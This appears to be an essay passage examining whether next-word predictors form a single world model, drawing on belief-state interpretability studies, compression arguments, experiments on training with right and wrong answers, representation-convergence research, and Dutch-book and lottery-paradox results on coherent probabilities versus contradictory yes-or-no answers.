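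*Deep de Finetti* (2023) uses de Finetti's theorem to connect next-word prediction with Bayesian inference about the hidden process behind a text. But word order matters in most text, and *Elicitation without Backpropagation* applies the theorem only to language models whose predictions are exchangeable. Other ways to check for mixture-like behaviour include a martingale test, which checks whether a model's predictions drift on average as it generates more data.

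### Belief states

A single world model can also contain a mixture. Suppose a source repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. An observer who knows this but starts watching at an unknown point must work out where in the cycle the source is. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state of the source, given everything seen so far.

If η is the row of probabilities before a symbol x arrives, the new row is

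η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source, starting in one given state, emits x and moves to another given state. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so the new probabilities add up to one. This update is Bayes' rule with the hidden states as hypotheses.

| Seen so far | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random bit is due | Next symbol is 1 | Symbol after next is 1 |
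|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Two ones in a row remove the uncertainty, because the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random bit. The last two rows give the same probability for the next symbol but different probabilities for the one after it, so a predictor that kept only its next-symbol probability would lose information it needs later.

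The observer has one account of how the source works and a mixture of three hypotheses about its current state. Conversely, any mixture can be described as one machine by treating the true hypothesis as a hidden state that never changes. The fair coin and the trick coin then form a two-state machine that stays in whichever state it started in. The choice between describing a predictor as many models and describing it as one model with an unknown state is therefore partly a matter of convention.

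Observations don't determine the machine either. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) studied all the world models that an agent could not tell apart using its inputs and outputs. They found that no single one is best for every purpose. For example, a model that uses less memory may be harder to interpret, because it replaces ordinary probabilities with numbers that don't behave like probabilities. Every model that an agent could compute in real time reduces to a standard form, but this form describes the observable behaviour and needn't match whatever produces it.

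In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states inside small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained one on sequences from a source with three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. Using linear regression on the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), they found a plane within the 64-dimensional activation space where the activations reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to the centre.

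A second source emitted two random bits followed by a bit that showed whether they differed. It had 36 belief states, many of which shared the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between activations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore contained information about symbols beyond the next one, though the researchers had to combine activations from all layers to recover it.

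The networks don't necessarily apply Bayes' rule one symbol at a time. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention, which combines information from earlier positions, adds a separate correction for each past symbol. This produces a different fractal, which later processing turns into approximately the correct belief states.

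Large language models also form belief states for sources that appear only in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 artificial sources. Linear decoders recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. Replacing the belief state in the activations with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, so the models were using the belief states. The researchers had picked sources that the models predicted well, and the result may not carry over to ordinary text.

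A network can also hold its beliefs in separate pieces. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent sources into one stream of symbols. Tracking all the joint possibilities would take 242 dimensions, but the activations came to occupy about ten, with a separate subspace for each source. When the sources were not fully separable, the networks still tended to track them separately early in training, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, found similarly separate beliefs about two interacting agents and could alter the belief about one without changing the belief about the other. They also proved that any joint process can be described as two agents interacting, so such a description is possible whether or not there are two agents.

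### Four senses of "single"

People who call a predictor a single model may mean any of four things.

- One probability distribution: all its probabilities fit together in one distribution.
- One account of the facts: it puts all its weight on one world hypothesis, meaning one hypothesis about what the facts are.
- One internal representation: its answers all draw on the same stored information.
- One set of flat answers: it answers each question with a plain yes or no, the answer is the same every time, and the answers are consistent with each other.

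A predictor can be single in any of the first three ways without having one set of definite answers. Suppose a text predictor has one coherent distribution in which the next word after a question is "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. A program that samples from it will give different answers in 42% of pairs of runs. Always choosing the more probable word removes the disagreement between runs, but answers to related questions can still contradict each other, even with only three possible worlds.

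A predictor with a single account of the facts can still give conflicting answers. A text predictor might put all its weight on modern astronomy and still predict that a passage by Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer, will place the Earth at the centre of the universe. After a page from a modern textbook, it would predict the opposite. Both predictions follow from the same account, which includes the fact that Ptolemy believed the Earth was at the centre.

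Balcells and colleagues trained decoders to predict the next letter from the models' intermediate activations. For most combinations of model and source, the decoders came closer to the true probabilities than the models' own outputs did. The decoders had the advantage of training on the true probabilities, but the information they used was already in the activations. If a decoder gives a letter a probability of 0.52 and the model's output gives it 0.48, rounding each to yes or no produces opposite answers from the same representation.

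## The argument that better compression forces one world model

Some prominent AI researchers expect compression to make a good enough predictor settle on one account of the facts and answer from it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called the patterns of human language a "projection of the world onto text". On this view, as Queloz and Beckmann recount in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a network can predict the next word well only by working out the reality that the text describes. In Sutskever's example, a predictor that has to name the culprit on the last page of a detective story must sort out the facts, lies and motives in that particular book.

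Jack Rae, another AI researcher, went further in a 2023 talk called "Compression for AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and treated compression as a synonym for intelligence. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, combines the two ideas, arguing that if one consistent mechanism produced all the data, a model that compresses the data better has a representation closer to that mechanism.

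With the implicit steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Better prediction is shorter code.
2. The data come from one world.
3. Contradictory beliefs cost extra bits.
4. So the best predictor holds one coherent account of that world.
5. So its answers express that account.

Step 3 relies on the idea that one world model takes fewer bits than several. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws, and someone who has the laws needs far fewer bits to record the positions. A predictor that also kept an incompatible astronomy would have more to store, and it would waste bits whenever it gave that astronomy any probability. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a post on the university's AI blog, says that language models can generalise because they compress their training data lossily, meaning that they can reconstruct it only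 approximately. A network that can't store everything also has a reason to store each fact once and use it everywhere.

### One world with many speakers

Step 1 is sound, since a predictor's summed log loss is the length of the code it produces for the text. One complaint is that this total leaves out the size of the model. Rae answers this by adding up the loss over the whole of training. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each new batch of text using the network's current predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their networks on it in the same way, so the sender never has to send the finished network. If the network's loss is 4 bits per token on the first million tokens and 2 bits on each of the next nine million, the compressed text takes 22 million bits. With a network that needs three million tokens to make the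 same improvement, it takes 26 million.

You can't tell from a code's length what kind of regularity made it short. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand, which shrinks it without teaching anyone anything new about the planets. They conclude that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes prediction possible, and therefore compression, but compression is not itself understanding. The objection has less force in the limit, because the shortest code would use Kepler's laws as well as the shorthand. For an actual network, though, a falling loss isn't enough to show that a world model is forming.

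Step 2 is true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. The one world contains people who contradict one another, and a compressor of text has to predict them all. Ren's assumption of one consistent mechanism can still hold if the mechanism includes the speakers, but then a consistent mechanism produces inconsistent text. Sutskever's example includes liars. If the butler is guilty, a predictor that has inferred this should still expect him to deny it.

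This causes trouble for step 3. Suppose 900 authors in a corpus write that the Earth is round and 100 write that it is flat, and nothing earlier in their texts indicates which they will write. A predictor that gives "round" a probability of 99.9% every time loses about 998 bits, nearly all of them on the 100 flat-Earthers. A predictor that gives it 90% loses 469 bits. If the texts do contain clues to their authors' views, a predictor that learns to use them can bring the loss close to zero. So a predictor that ignores a false belief that people hold compresses the corpus less well.

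A defender of step 3 can still hold that false beliefs take many bits to encode when they are irregular. Suppose 5,000 maths problems each have a wrong answer. If every error is an independent draw from 12 equally likely mistakes, recording which mistake occurred takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, per problem, and nearly 18,000 bits altogether. If all the errors follow from one false rule, a predictor can learn the rule once and need almost no extra bits afterwards. By this reasoning, compression would work against scattered errors but not against a systematic falsehood.

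### Networks trained on right and wrong answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora, the error was chosen at random from the mistakes that the generating program could make, which averaged 12 per problem. In others, the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type followed one false rule.

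Research on contradictory data usually compares the probability a model gives to the correct solution with the probability it gives to one wrong solution. Krestnikov points out that this comparison favours the correct solution even when the model has no preference. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half evenly over ten mistakes. The correct solution has 0.5 and each mistake has 0.05, so the correct one wins every time. Krestnikov's measure adds up the mistakes instead:

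share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)],

where the sum runs over every wrong solution the program could have generated. The model in the example scores 50%, as does any model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data. A preference for correct answers has to show up as a share above 50%.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pairwise wins, random errors | Share, one false rule |
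|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest network gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected with no preference. On a separately generated corpus, the figure was 59.4%. The pairwise comparison makes the same preference look about four times as large. The smaller networks' low shares don't show that they preferred mistakes, because small networks also spread probability over solutions that never occurred. Even on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest network gave the correct answer only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

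Correct answers had no advantage over answers from a single false rule at any size. The networks gave higher probability to the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs. This was below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. Pairwise comparison is fair here because a single rule gives only one wrong solution. When the false rule made up 60% of the corpus, the networks gave higher probability to the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when it made up 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by one fixed scheme that turned every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". The networks gave higher probability to the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

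A further experiment used networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and varied only how each error in the corpus was chosen from a fixed list. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%, above the null of 50%. The share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% when one visible digit in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts was added to the result, a pattern the networks could learn. With a single false rule, the share stayed within a point of 50%.

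A share below 50% doesn't show that these networks had adopted the false system. In the 474-million-parameter network, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected. The other wrong answers on the list accounted for the rest of the shortfall. The network may have shifted towards the false system or just become less sure of the correct answer, and it's impossible to tell which from Krestnikov's saved outputs.

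Krestnikov has withdrawn both experiments meant to show that compression causes the preference for correct answers. In one, each type of problem had several false rules, with one chosen at random. The correct answer won 47% of pairwise comparisons with one false rule and 79% with two. But its share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The increase in wins came from splitting the same amount of wrong probability between two answers, although it had seemed to come from having to record which rule applied.

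The other experiment kept a single deterministic rule and increased the number of constants in it from 1 to 64, which made the rule take more bits to describe. If compression were responsible, the correct answer should have gained as the false rule grew. In the 86-million-parameter network, the correct answer's share went from 55.6% with one constant to 51.3% with 64. It rose, to 71.8%, only if Krestnikov counted the one wrong answer in the corpus and ignored the others the rule could have produced. It is also unclear why the correct answer beat the one-constant version, which is a single false rule. Unlike the other false rules, that version corrupts only the first multiplication in the solution, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the result.

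These results count against step 3 as a general claim. The networks did worse with a false system when they couldn't predict its output, but the length of the system's description made no difference. When trained on a true system and an equally regular false one, they learned both and divided their probability about evenly between them, as a mixture would.

The defender can reply that real falsehoods are connected to other facts. Someone who used a false multiplication rule for invoices would soon find that the totals disagreed with the bank's, and people would write about the disagreement. A falsehood that stays consistent with everything else people write about may need a very long description. Krestnikov mentions a variant with chained verification steps that raised pairwise wins against a coherent false rule, but did not measure the share. The networks were also far smaller than commercial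 models. The experiments give me no reason to reject this reply for facts that leave many traces in text, but it hardly applies to a disputed event that only two witnesses ever described.

### When one hypothesis dominates

Step 4 conflicts with the earlier result that the mixture has the shortest code, which implies that a perfect compressor would average over hypotheses. The defender's best reply is that the saving from averaging vanishes as one hypothesis comes to dominate. At a posterior weight of 99.9%, the saving is 0.0014 bits for the entire corpus, too little to justify building a second model of astronomy. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, which on many questions is more than enough to make one hypothesis about the facts dominate.

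The reply succeeds for such questions, but not for those on which the surviving hypotheses predict the same text. It also doesn't account for uncertainty about who wrote each new document. Even if all the weight is on one account of the world, including which sorts of people write what, the author of a new page is still uncertain. If the most probable author has a posterior weight of 1/2 given the page, averaging over authors saves one bit compared with a code that names a single author, or a billion bits over a billion such pages. The best compressor therefore keeps averaging over authors even when it uses a single account of the world.

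A defender could accept all this and say that one coherent account remains, which includes the speakers and their beliefs. That seems the most defensible version of step 4, but it is weaker than the original, because an account of who believes what can predict text well without settling who is right. The code includes facts only where they help to predict what people write. In Krestnikov's evenly divided corpora, nothing about the frequencies or the format marked one system of arithmetic as the true one.

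### Converging representations

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis could support step 4 more directly. If networks that learn from different data arrive at the same internal representation, a shared reality would be a natural explanation. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) summarises the causes that Huh and colleagues proposed for this convergence: networks are biased towards simple solutions, larger networks more strongly, and each additional task rules out some representations that would otherwise work.

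Huh and colleagues' test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision network processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each item, the test found the ten nearest neighbours according to each network's activations and counted how many appeared on both lists. A score of 1 means the lists always match. The score tended to be higher for more capable language models.

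Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size alone can inflate similarity scores. On several measures, wider networks (those with more activations per layer) look more alike by chance. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report the highest-scoring pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only the similarity above a level that shuffled data rarely reach. If shuffled data exceed 0.30 only 5% of the time, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

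Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Much of the apparent convergence disappeared on global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of the inputs. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one such measure, centred kernel alignment, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. The networks increasingly agreed about which inputs are neighbours but not about the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They offer it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since matching the whole arrangement would also match the neighbourhoods, while the reverse doesn't hold.

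In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbourhoods match in detail. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so a high overlap may only mean that both networks put cars with cars. In a larger collection, the vision network's nearest neighbour for a car can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car in any pose. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between vision and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 or more, so the larger collection can't be the whole explanation. When they let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, the agreement between pictures and text stayed stable.

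Koepke and colleagues also extended the comparison to 55 language models. Among recent models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer went with a closer match to the vision network. More detailed captions improved the match, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On this evidence, vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

Two other papers argue that the problem lies in inferring the claim from the measurements. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges the criteria for alignment in a lattice. The convergence claimed by the Platonic hypothesis is at the top, and neighbour overlap, the main evidence for it, is near the bottom. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between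 them is hard to interpret.

The hypothesis has better support where networks learn the same dynamics. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how simulated environments change, including a maze and a rope. Each network received its input from a different fixed vision model. During training, the internal representations of the predictors with transformer-based vision models generally became more similar. The researchers could also splice layers from one predictor into another using a small trained adapter, and several pairs kept most of their planning performance. A predictor that used ResNet, an older vision model design, did not converge with the rest. Learning to predict the same world evidently makes networks more alike, but their architecture also matters.

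The brain imaging evidence is similarly mixed. In the 25 studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, the activations of larger language models often predicted brain activity better than those of smaller ones. In one of these studies, the advantage shrank or reversed once the researchers controlled for the number of activations.

What any of this would show about beliefs is a separate question. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The correlation doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses and is always right. Finding the same state in a second network doesn't settle it either. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the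 rest of the system does with the state, which similarity scores don't measure. They allow a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations.

Even on that reading, similarity scores don't determine a network's beliefs. Suppose one direction in activation space separates the sentences a network treats as true from those it treats as false. Reflecting the activations along that direction swaps the two groups but preserves every distance between sentences, so neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment both give a perfect score. Yet a later layer that read "true" from one side would now reverse every verdict. Similarity scores are therefore evidence about which inputs networks treat as alike, but they don't show how much probability a network assigns to a claim. They also don't show that it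 has a single hypothesis, since two mixtures with the same belief states could match perfectly.

### A faithful map and illegal turns

Step 5 can fail even for a network with an accurate account of one world. A transformer trained on taxi rides is a good test case, because its data describe a single city and contain no lies. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained such networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. The best network, which learned from routes that wandered at random, chose turns 99% of the time that the streets allow. But when they reconstructed a street map from its outputs, the map was a tangle, and they concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the true one.

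Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found the map inside the same network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They could also read off which intersection came next for 89.2% of the legal moves they tested. To check that the network used this information, they edited its activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the goal. For 94% of intersections, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials.

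The same network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides in the test that Vafa and colleagues used for their reconstruction. Its training rides had started nine moves from their destination, while the median test ride started 32 moves away. The network represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their patterns overlap. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far off, the signal for the taxi's position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can outweigh it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Beckmann and colleagues confirmed this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move, which reduced the share of rides with an illegal turn from 8.5% to 2.7%.

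One of Vafa and colleagues' tests closely resembles a consistency check. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs, and 94 failed. In all 146, the activations encoded the correct intersection after both routes. The failures arose later, when the continuation led into the long, unfamiliar rides that the network handles badly. A good score can also mislead. A smaller network made illegal turns on only 3.3% of test rides because it tracked the taxi's position more reliably than the larger network, although their maps were about equally accurate.

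This result supports the earlier steps of the compression argument in a world with a fixed set of places and fully predictable moves. Prediction alone produced an accurate map there, and a study that had seemed to show otherwise was misleading. But the result also shows that a consistent map can produce inconsistent outputs, so the outputs are a poor guide to whether the map exists.

An illegal turn is a prediction error, and training on longer rides would probably make it rarer. With text, however, a predictor's answers can differ from its account without any prediction error. For example, a predictor that has identified the butler as the murderer can still be right to predict that he will deny it, and better compression would make that denial more probable.

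## Coherent probabilities and contradictory yes-or-no answers

A predictor's weights change as it reads more text, so the guarantees of averaging are easier to see if we hold the weights fixed and ask several related questions at once.

Suppose a burglar got into a locked house without breaking anything. The evidence leaves three possible worlds, in which the burglar had only a key, only an accomplice inside, or both. A detective gives each world a weight of 1/3. Let A be the claim that the burglar had a key, and B the claim that there was an accomplice.

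| Claim | World 1: key only | World 2: both | World 3: accomplice only | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | false | 2/3 |
| B | false | true | true | 2/3 |
| A and B | false | true | false | 1/3 |

The three probabilities are coherent, since they all come from the same weights.

### Why a mixture is safe from Dutch books

A second detective gives A and B probabilities of 0.7 each, and "A and B" a probability of 0.2. This detective pays a bookmaker 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and another 70 cents for a matching ticket on B. The detective also sells the bookmaker a ticket on "A and B" for 20 cents, and so has paid $1.20 on balance. In worlds 1 and 3, one of the detective's tickets pays $1. In world 2 both pay, but the detective owes the bookmaker $1 on the third ticket. The detective gets back $1 in every world, and so always loses 20 cents.

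The Dutch book theorem states that if someone's probabilities break the axioms of probability, a bookmaker can always construct a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. Conversely, if the probabilities obey the axioms, no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this converse to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955. The proof is short when there are finitely many worlds and bets. The fair price of a ticket is its average payout over the worlds, weighted by their probabilities. Trading at that price has an average gain of zero, and so does any combination of such trades. A combination that lost money in every world would also lose money on average, so there can't be one.

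A weighted average of coherent probabilities is coherent, so mixtures of hypotheses are coherent, just like mixtures of worlds. Conversely, de Finetti proved that for a finite list of claims, any coherent set of probabilities is a weighted average of the claims' truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) in the possible worlds. Coherence alone therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster believes in one world or spreads belief over many, because certainty is the case where one world has all the weight.

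The theorem also yields a measure of how incoherent someone is. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stake. The second detective loses 20 cents on three one-dollar tickets, or about 6.7 cents per dollar. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof of the known result that this number is also the distance to coherence. The probabilities can be made coherent by changing each one by at most this amount, and no smaller limit is enough. Here, it is enough to lower the probabilities of A and B to 0.633 each and raise that of "A and B" to 0.267.

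A guaranteed loss harms only people who take the bets, and the detective can refuse them. A careless bookmaker might also take the wrong side of every bet, which would guarantee the detective a profit. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book and uses it to question why only sure losses should count. Coherence is also demanding, because it requires certainty about every logical truth. Someone who gives a difficult theorem a probability of 1/2 because nobody has proved it yet is open to a sure loss, although 1/2 may be the most sensible probability.

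### Better scores in every world

Another defence of coherence relies on accuracy rather than betting. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the sum of the squared distances between each probability and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). If the burglar had only a key, the second detective's penalty is 0.3² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.62. The corrected probabilities of 0.633, 0.633 and 0.267 have a penalty of about 0.607. The correction lowers the penalty by the same 0.013 in the other two worlds, so the detective would do better to adopt it even without learning more about the burglary.

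Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every possible world, and that no coherent set can be replaced in this way. With the Brier score, the proof is geometric. Each world is a point whose coordinates are the truth values of the claims, and the coherent forecasts form the solid shape with those points as its corners (a triangle for the burglary). An incoherent forecast lies outside the shape. Moving it to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every corner, which lowers its penalty in every world.

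Predd and colleagues' theorem applies to any continuous scoring rule that is proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score only if they report the probability they hold. The absolute distance from the truth is not a proper score. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6, but the lowest penalty, 0.4, for reporting 1. The theorem also requires the total penalty to be a sum of separate penalties for each claim. *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) recounts how Nielsen and Pruss later removed that requirement, after another philosopher's proof turned out to have flaws.

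A coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate. A third detective is certain that there was an accomplice and no key, which is a coherent forecast. If the burglar had a key and no accomplice, this detective's penalty is 2, more than three times that of the incoherent detective. The theorem guarantees only that for each incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast beats it. Other coherent forecasts may be much worse. Andrews likewise points out that an AI system's beliefs could be coherent and still be terrible.

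### From probabilities to flat answers

The first detective now has to answer yes or no. The natural policy is to say yes to any claim with a probability above one half. The detective then says yes to A, yes to B and no to "A and B". These answers contradict each other, although the probabilities behind them are coherent.

Another policy is to draw a world at random for each question, according to the weights, and answer as if that world were real. The answers are then yes to A with probability 2/3, yes to B with probability 2/3 and yes to "A and B" with probability 1/3, all independently. There are two ways to get a contradiction:

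- Yes, yes, no has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27.
- Yes to "A and B" with a no to A or B (or both) has probability 1/3 × (1 − 4/9) = 5/27.

They add up to 13/27, or about 48%. In another 2 cases out of 27, all three answers are no, which is logically consistent but doesn't fit any of the three worlds.

The detective could also draw one world and answer all three questions from it, so that the answers never contradict each other. But if the weights are right, the drawn world is wrong two times out of three, and each time two of the three answers are wrong.

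| Policy | Chance of a contradiction | Expected wrong answers out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Yes above one half | 100% | 1 |
| New world for each question | 48% | 1.33 |
| One world for all questions | 0% | 1.33 |

The contradictory policy makes the fewest expected errors. It gets exactly one answer wrong in every world, whereas any consistent set of answers has at least 4/3 expected errors. A test that marks each answer separately therefore favours the contradictory policy. Counting errors is equivalent to scoring by absolute distance, and by that measure even the coherent probabilities do worse than the contradictory answers, with a penalty of 4/3 against 1 in every world. The Brier score reverses the order. If we treat the contradictory answers as probabilities of 1, 1 and 0, their Brier penalty is 1 in every world, while the coherent probabilities have a penalty of 2/3.

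This kind of contradiction can't arise if one world has more than half the weight. Every claim that is true in that world then has a probability above one half, and every false one has a probability below it, so the answers describe that world. This supports the argument that enough data makes a predictor's answers consistent. But a world has to include an answer to every question, and its weight shrinks as the number of questions grows. Fourteen unrelated claims with a probability of 95% each have only a 49% chance of all being true. A forecaster who says yes whenever a claim's probability is above one half will say yes to each of the fourteen claims but no when asked whether all of them are true.

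### Lotteries and parliaments

Requiring more than a bare majority of the weight doesn't solve the problem. Henry Kyburg showed this in 1961 with the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every claim with a probability of at least 99% accepts that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket, but also that one of them will win. For any higher threshold short of certainty, a bigger lottery produces the same contradiction.

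Groups run into the same difficulty when they vote. Romeijn and Douven's slides *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* (2006) describe a parliament of three members. One accepts A but not B, another accepts B but not A, and the third accepts both. Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts A, a majority accepts B, and a majority rejects "A and B". This is called the discursive dilemma. Its table of votes matches the burglary table, with members in place of worlds, because applying a threshold of one half to equally weighted worlds is the same as taking a majority vote among them.

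Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No voting rule can guarantee the parliament a consistent and complete collective opinion if it lets members hold any consistent and complete set of opinions, gives them an equal say, treats every proposition alike, and decides each one solely by the votes on it. Douven and Romeijn (2007) extended the result to rules under which the verdict on one proposition may depend on the votes on others, but they needed stronger assumptions about which propositions are up for a vote.

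They relied on a theorem by Douven and Timothy Williamson about equally probable worlds, which the burglary example can illustrate. Suppose the detective follows a purely formal rule, one that uses only probabilities and logical relations, and the rule permits belief in A, which is true in worlds 1 and 2. Because the worlds have equal weight, nothing formal distinguishes them, so the rule must also permit belief in "world 2 or 3" and "world 1 or 3". But no world satisfies all three claims. If the detective may also believe whatever follows from accepted claims, the detective ends up believing a contradiction. As Douven and Romeijn explain, this defeats a family of proposals on which a high probability justifies belief unless a formally defined exception applies.

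To stay consistent, a detective who weights the possibilities equally must therefore either accept only certainties or choose using something other than formal features. Contradictory yes-or-no answers are poor evidence of incoherent probabilities, because a coherent forecaster can produce them by following a sensible rule for each question.

### How philosophers relate flat belief to probability

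One response is to stop asking for flat beliefs, which Richard Jeffrey considered a relic that degrees of belief would replace. On this view, the detective should report 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the contradiction comes only from rounding those probabilities to yes or no. Gilbert Harman took nearly the opposite position, that people hold few explicit probabilities and reason mostly with flat beliefs, some of which are harder to give up than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* surveys both positions and attempts to connect the two kinds of belief.

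The simplest way to connect probabilities to yes-or-no beliefs is to believe only what has a probability of 1. Such beliefs are always consistent, but there are very few of them. Under this rule, someone who believes that Millard Fillmore was the 13th US president would have to risk a million dollars on it to win one dollar. Bayes' rule could never lower that probability, so no later evidence could change the person's mind.

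Kyburg kept the threshold for acceptance below certainty and dropped the requirement to believe everything that follows from one's beliefs. The detective can then accept A and accept B without accepting "A and B". This fits how the yes-yes-no answers arise, but it makes plain yes-or-no answers less useful to other people. Someone who hears "yes" to A and "yes" to B can't safely conclude "A and B", and drawing conclusions from several answers is a major use of answers.

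Some distributions avoid the conflict. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition under which a threshold above one half produces beliefs that include all their own consequences. One accepted claim must imply all the others, and each world where that claim is true must have more weight than all the worlds where it is false combined. Suppose the burglary weights are 0.6 for a key only, 0.3 for both and 0.1 for an accomplice only.

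- With a threshold of 0.55, the detective believes that there was a key and no accomplice, and everything that follows from this.
- With a threshold of 0.65, the detective believes that there was a key (0.9) and that the burglar didn't have both (0.7), but not the consequence that there was only a key (0.6).
- With a threshold of 0.8, the detective believes only that there was a key and what follows from that.

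A stricter threshold can cause a failure that a looser one avoids. With equal weights on the three worlds, the threshold must exceed 2/3 to avoid the failure, and then only claims with probability 1 pass.

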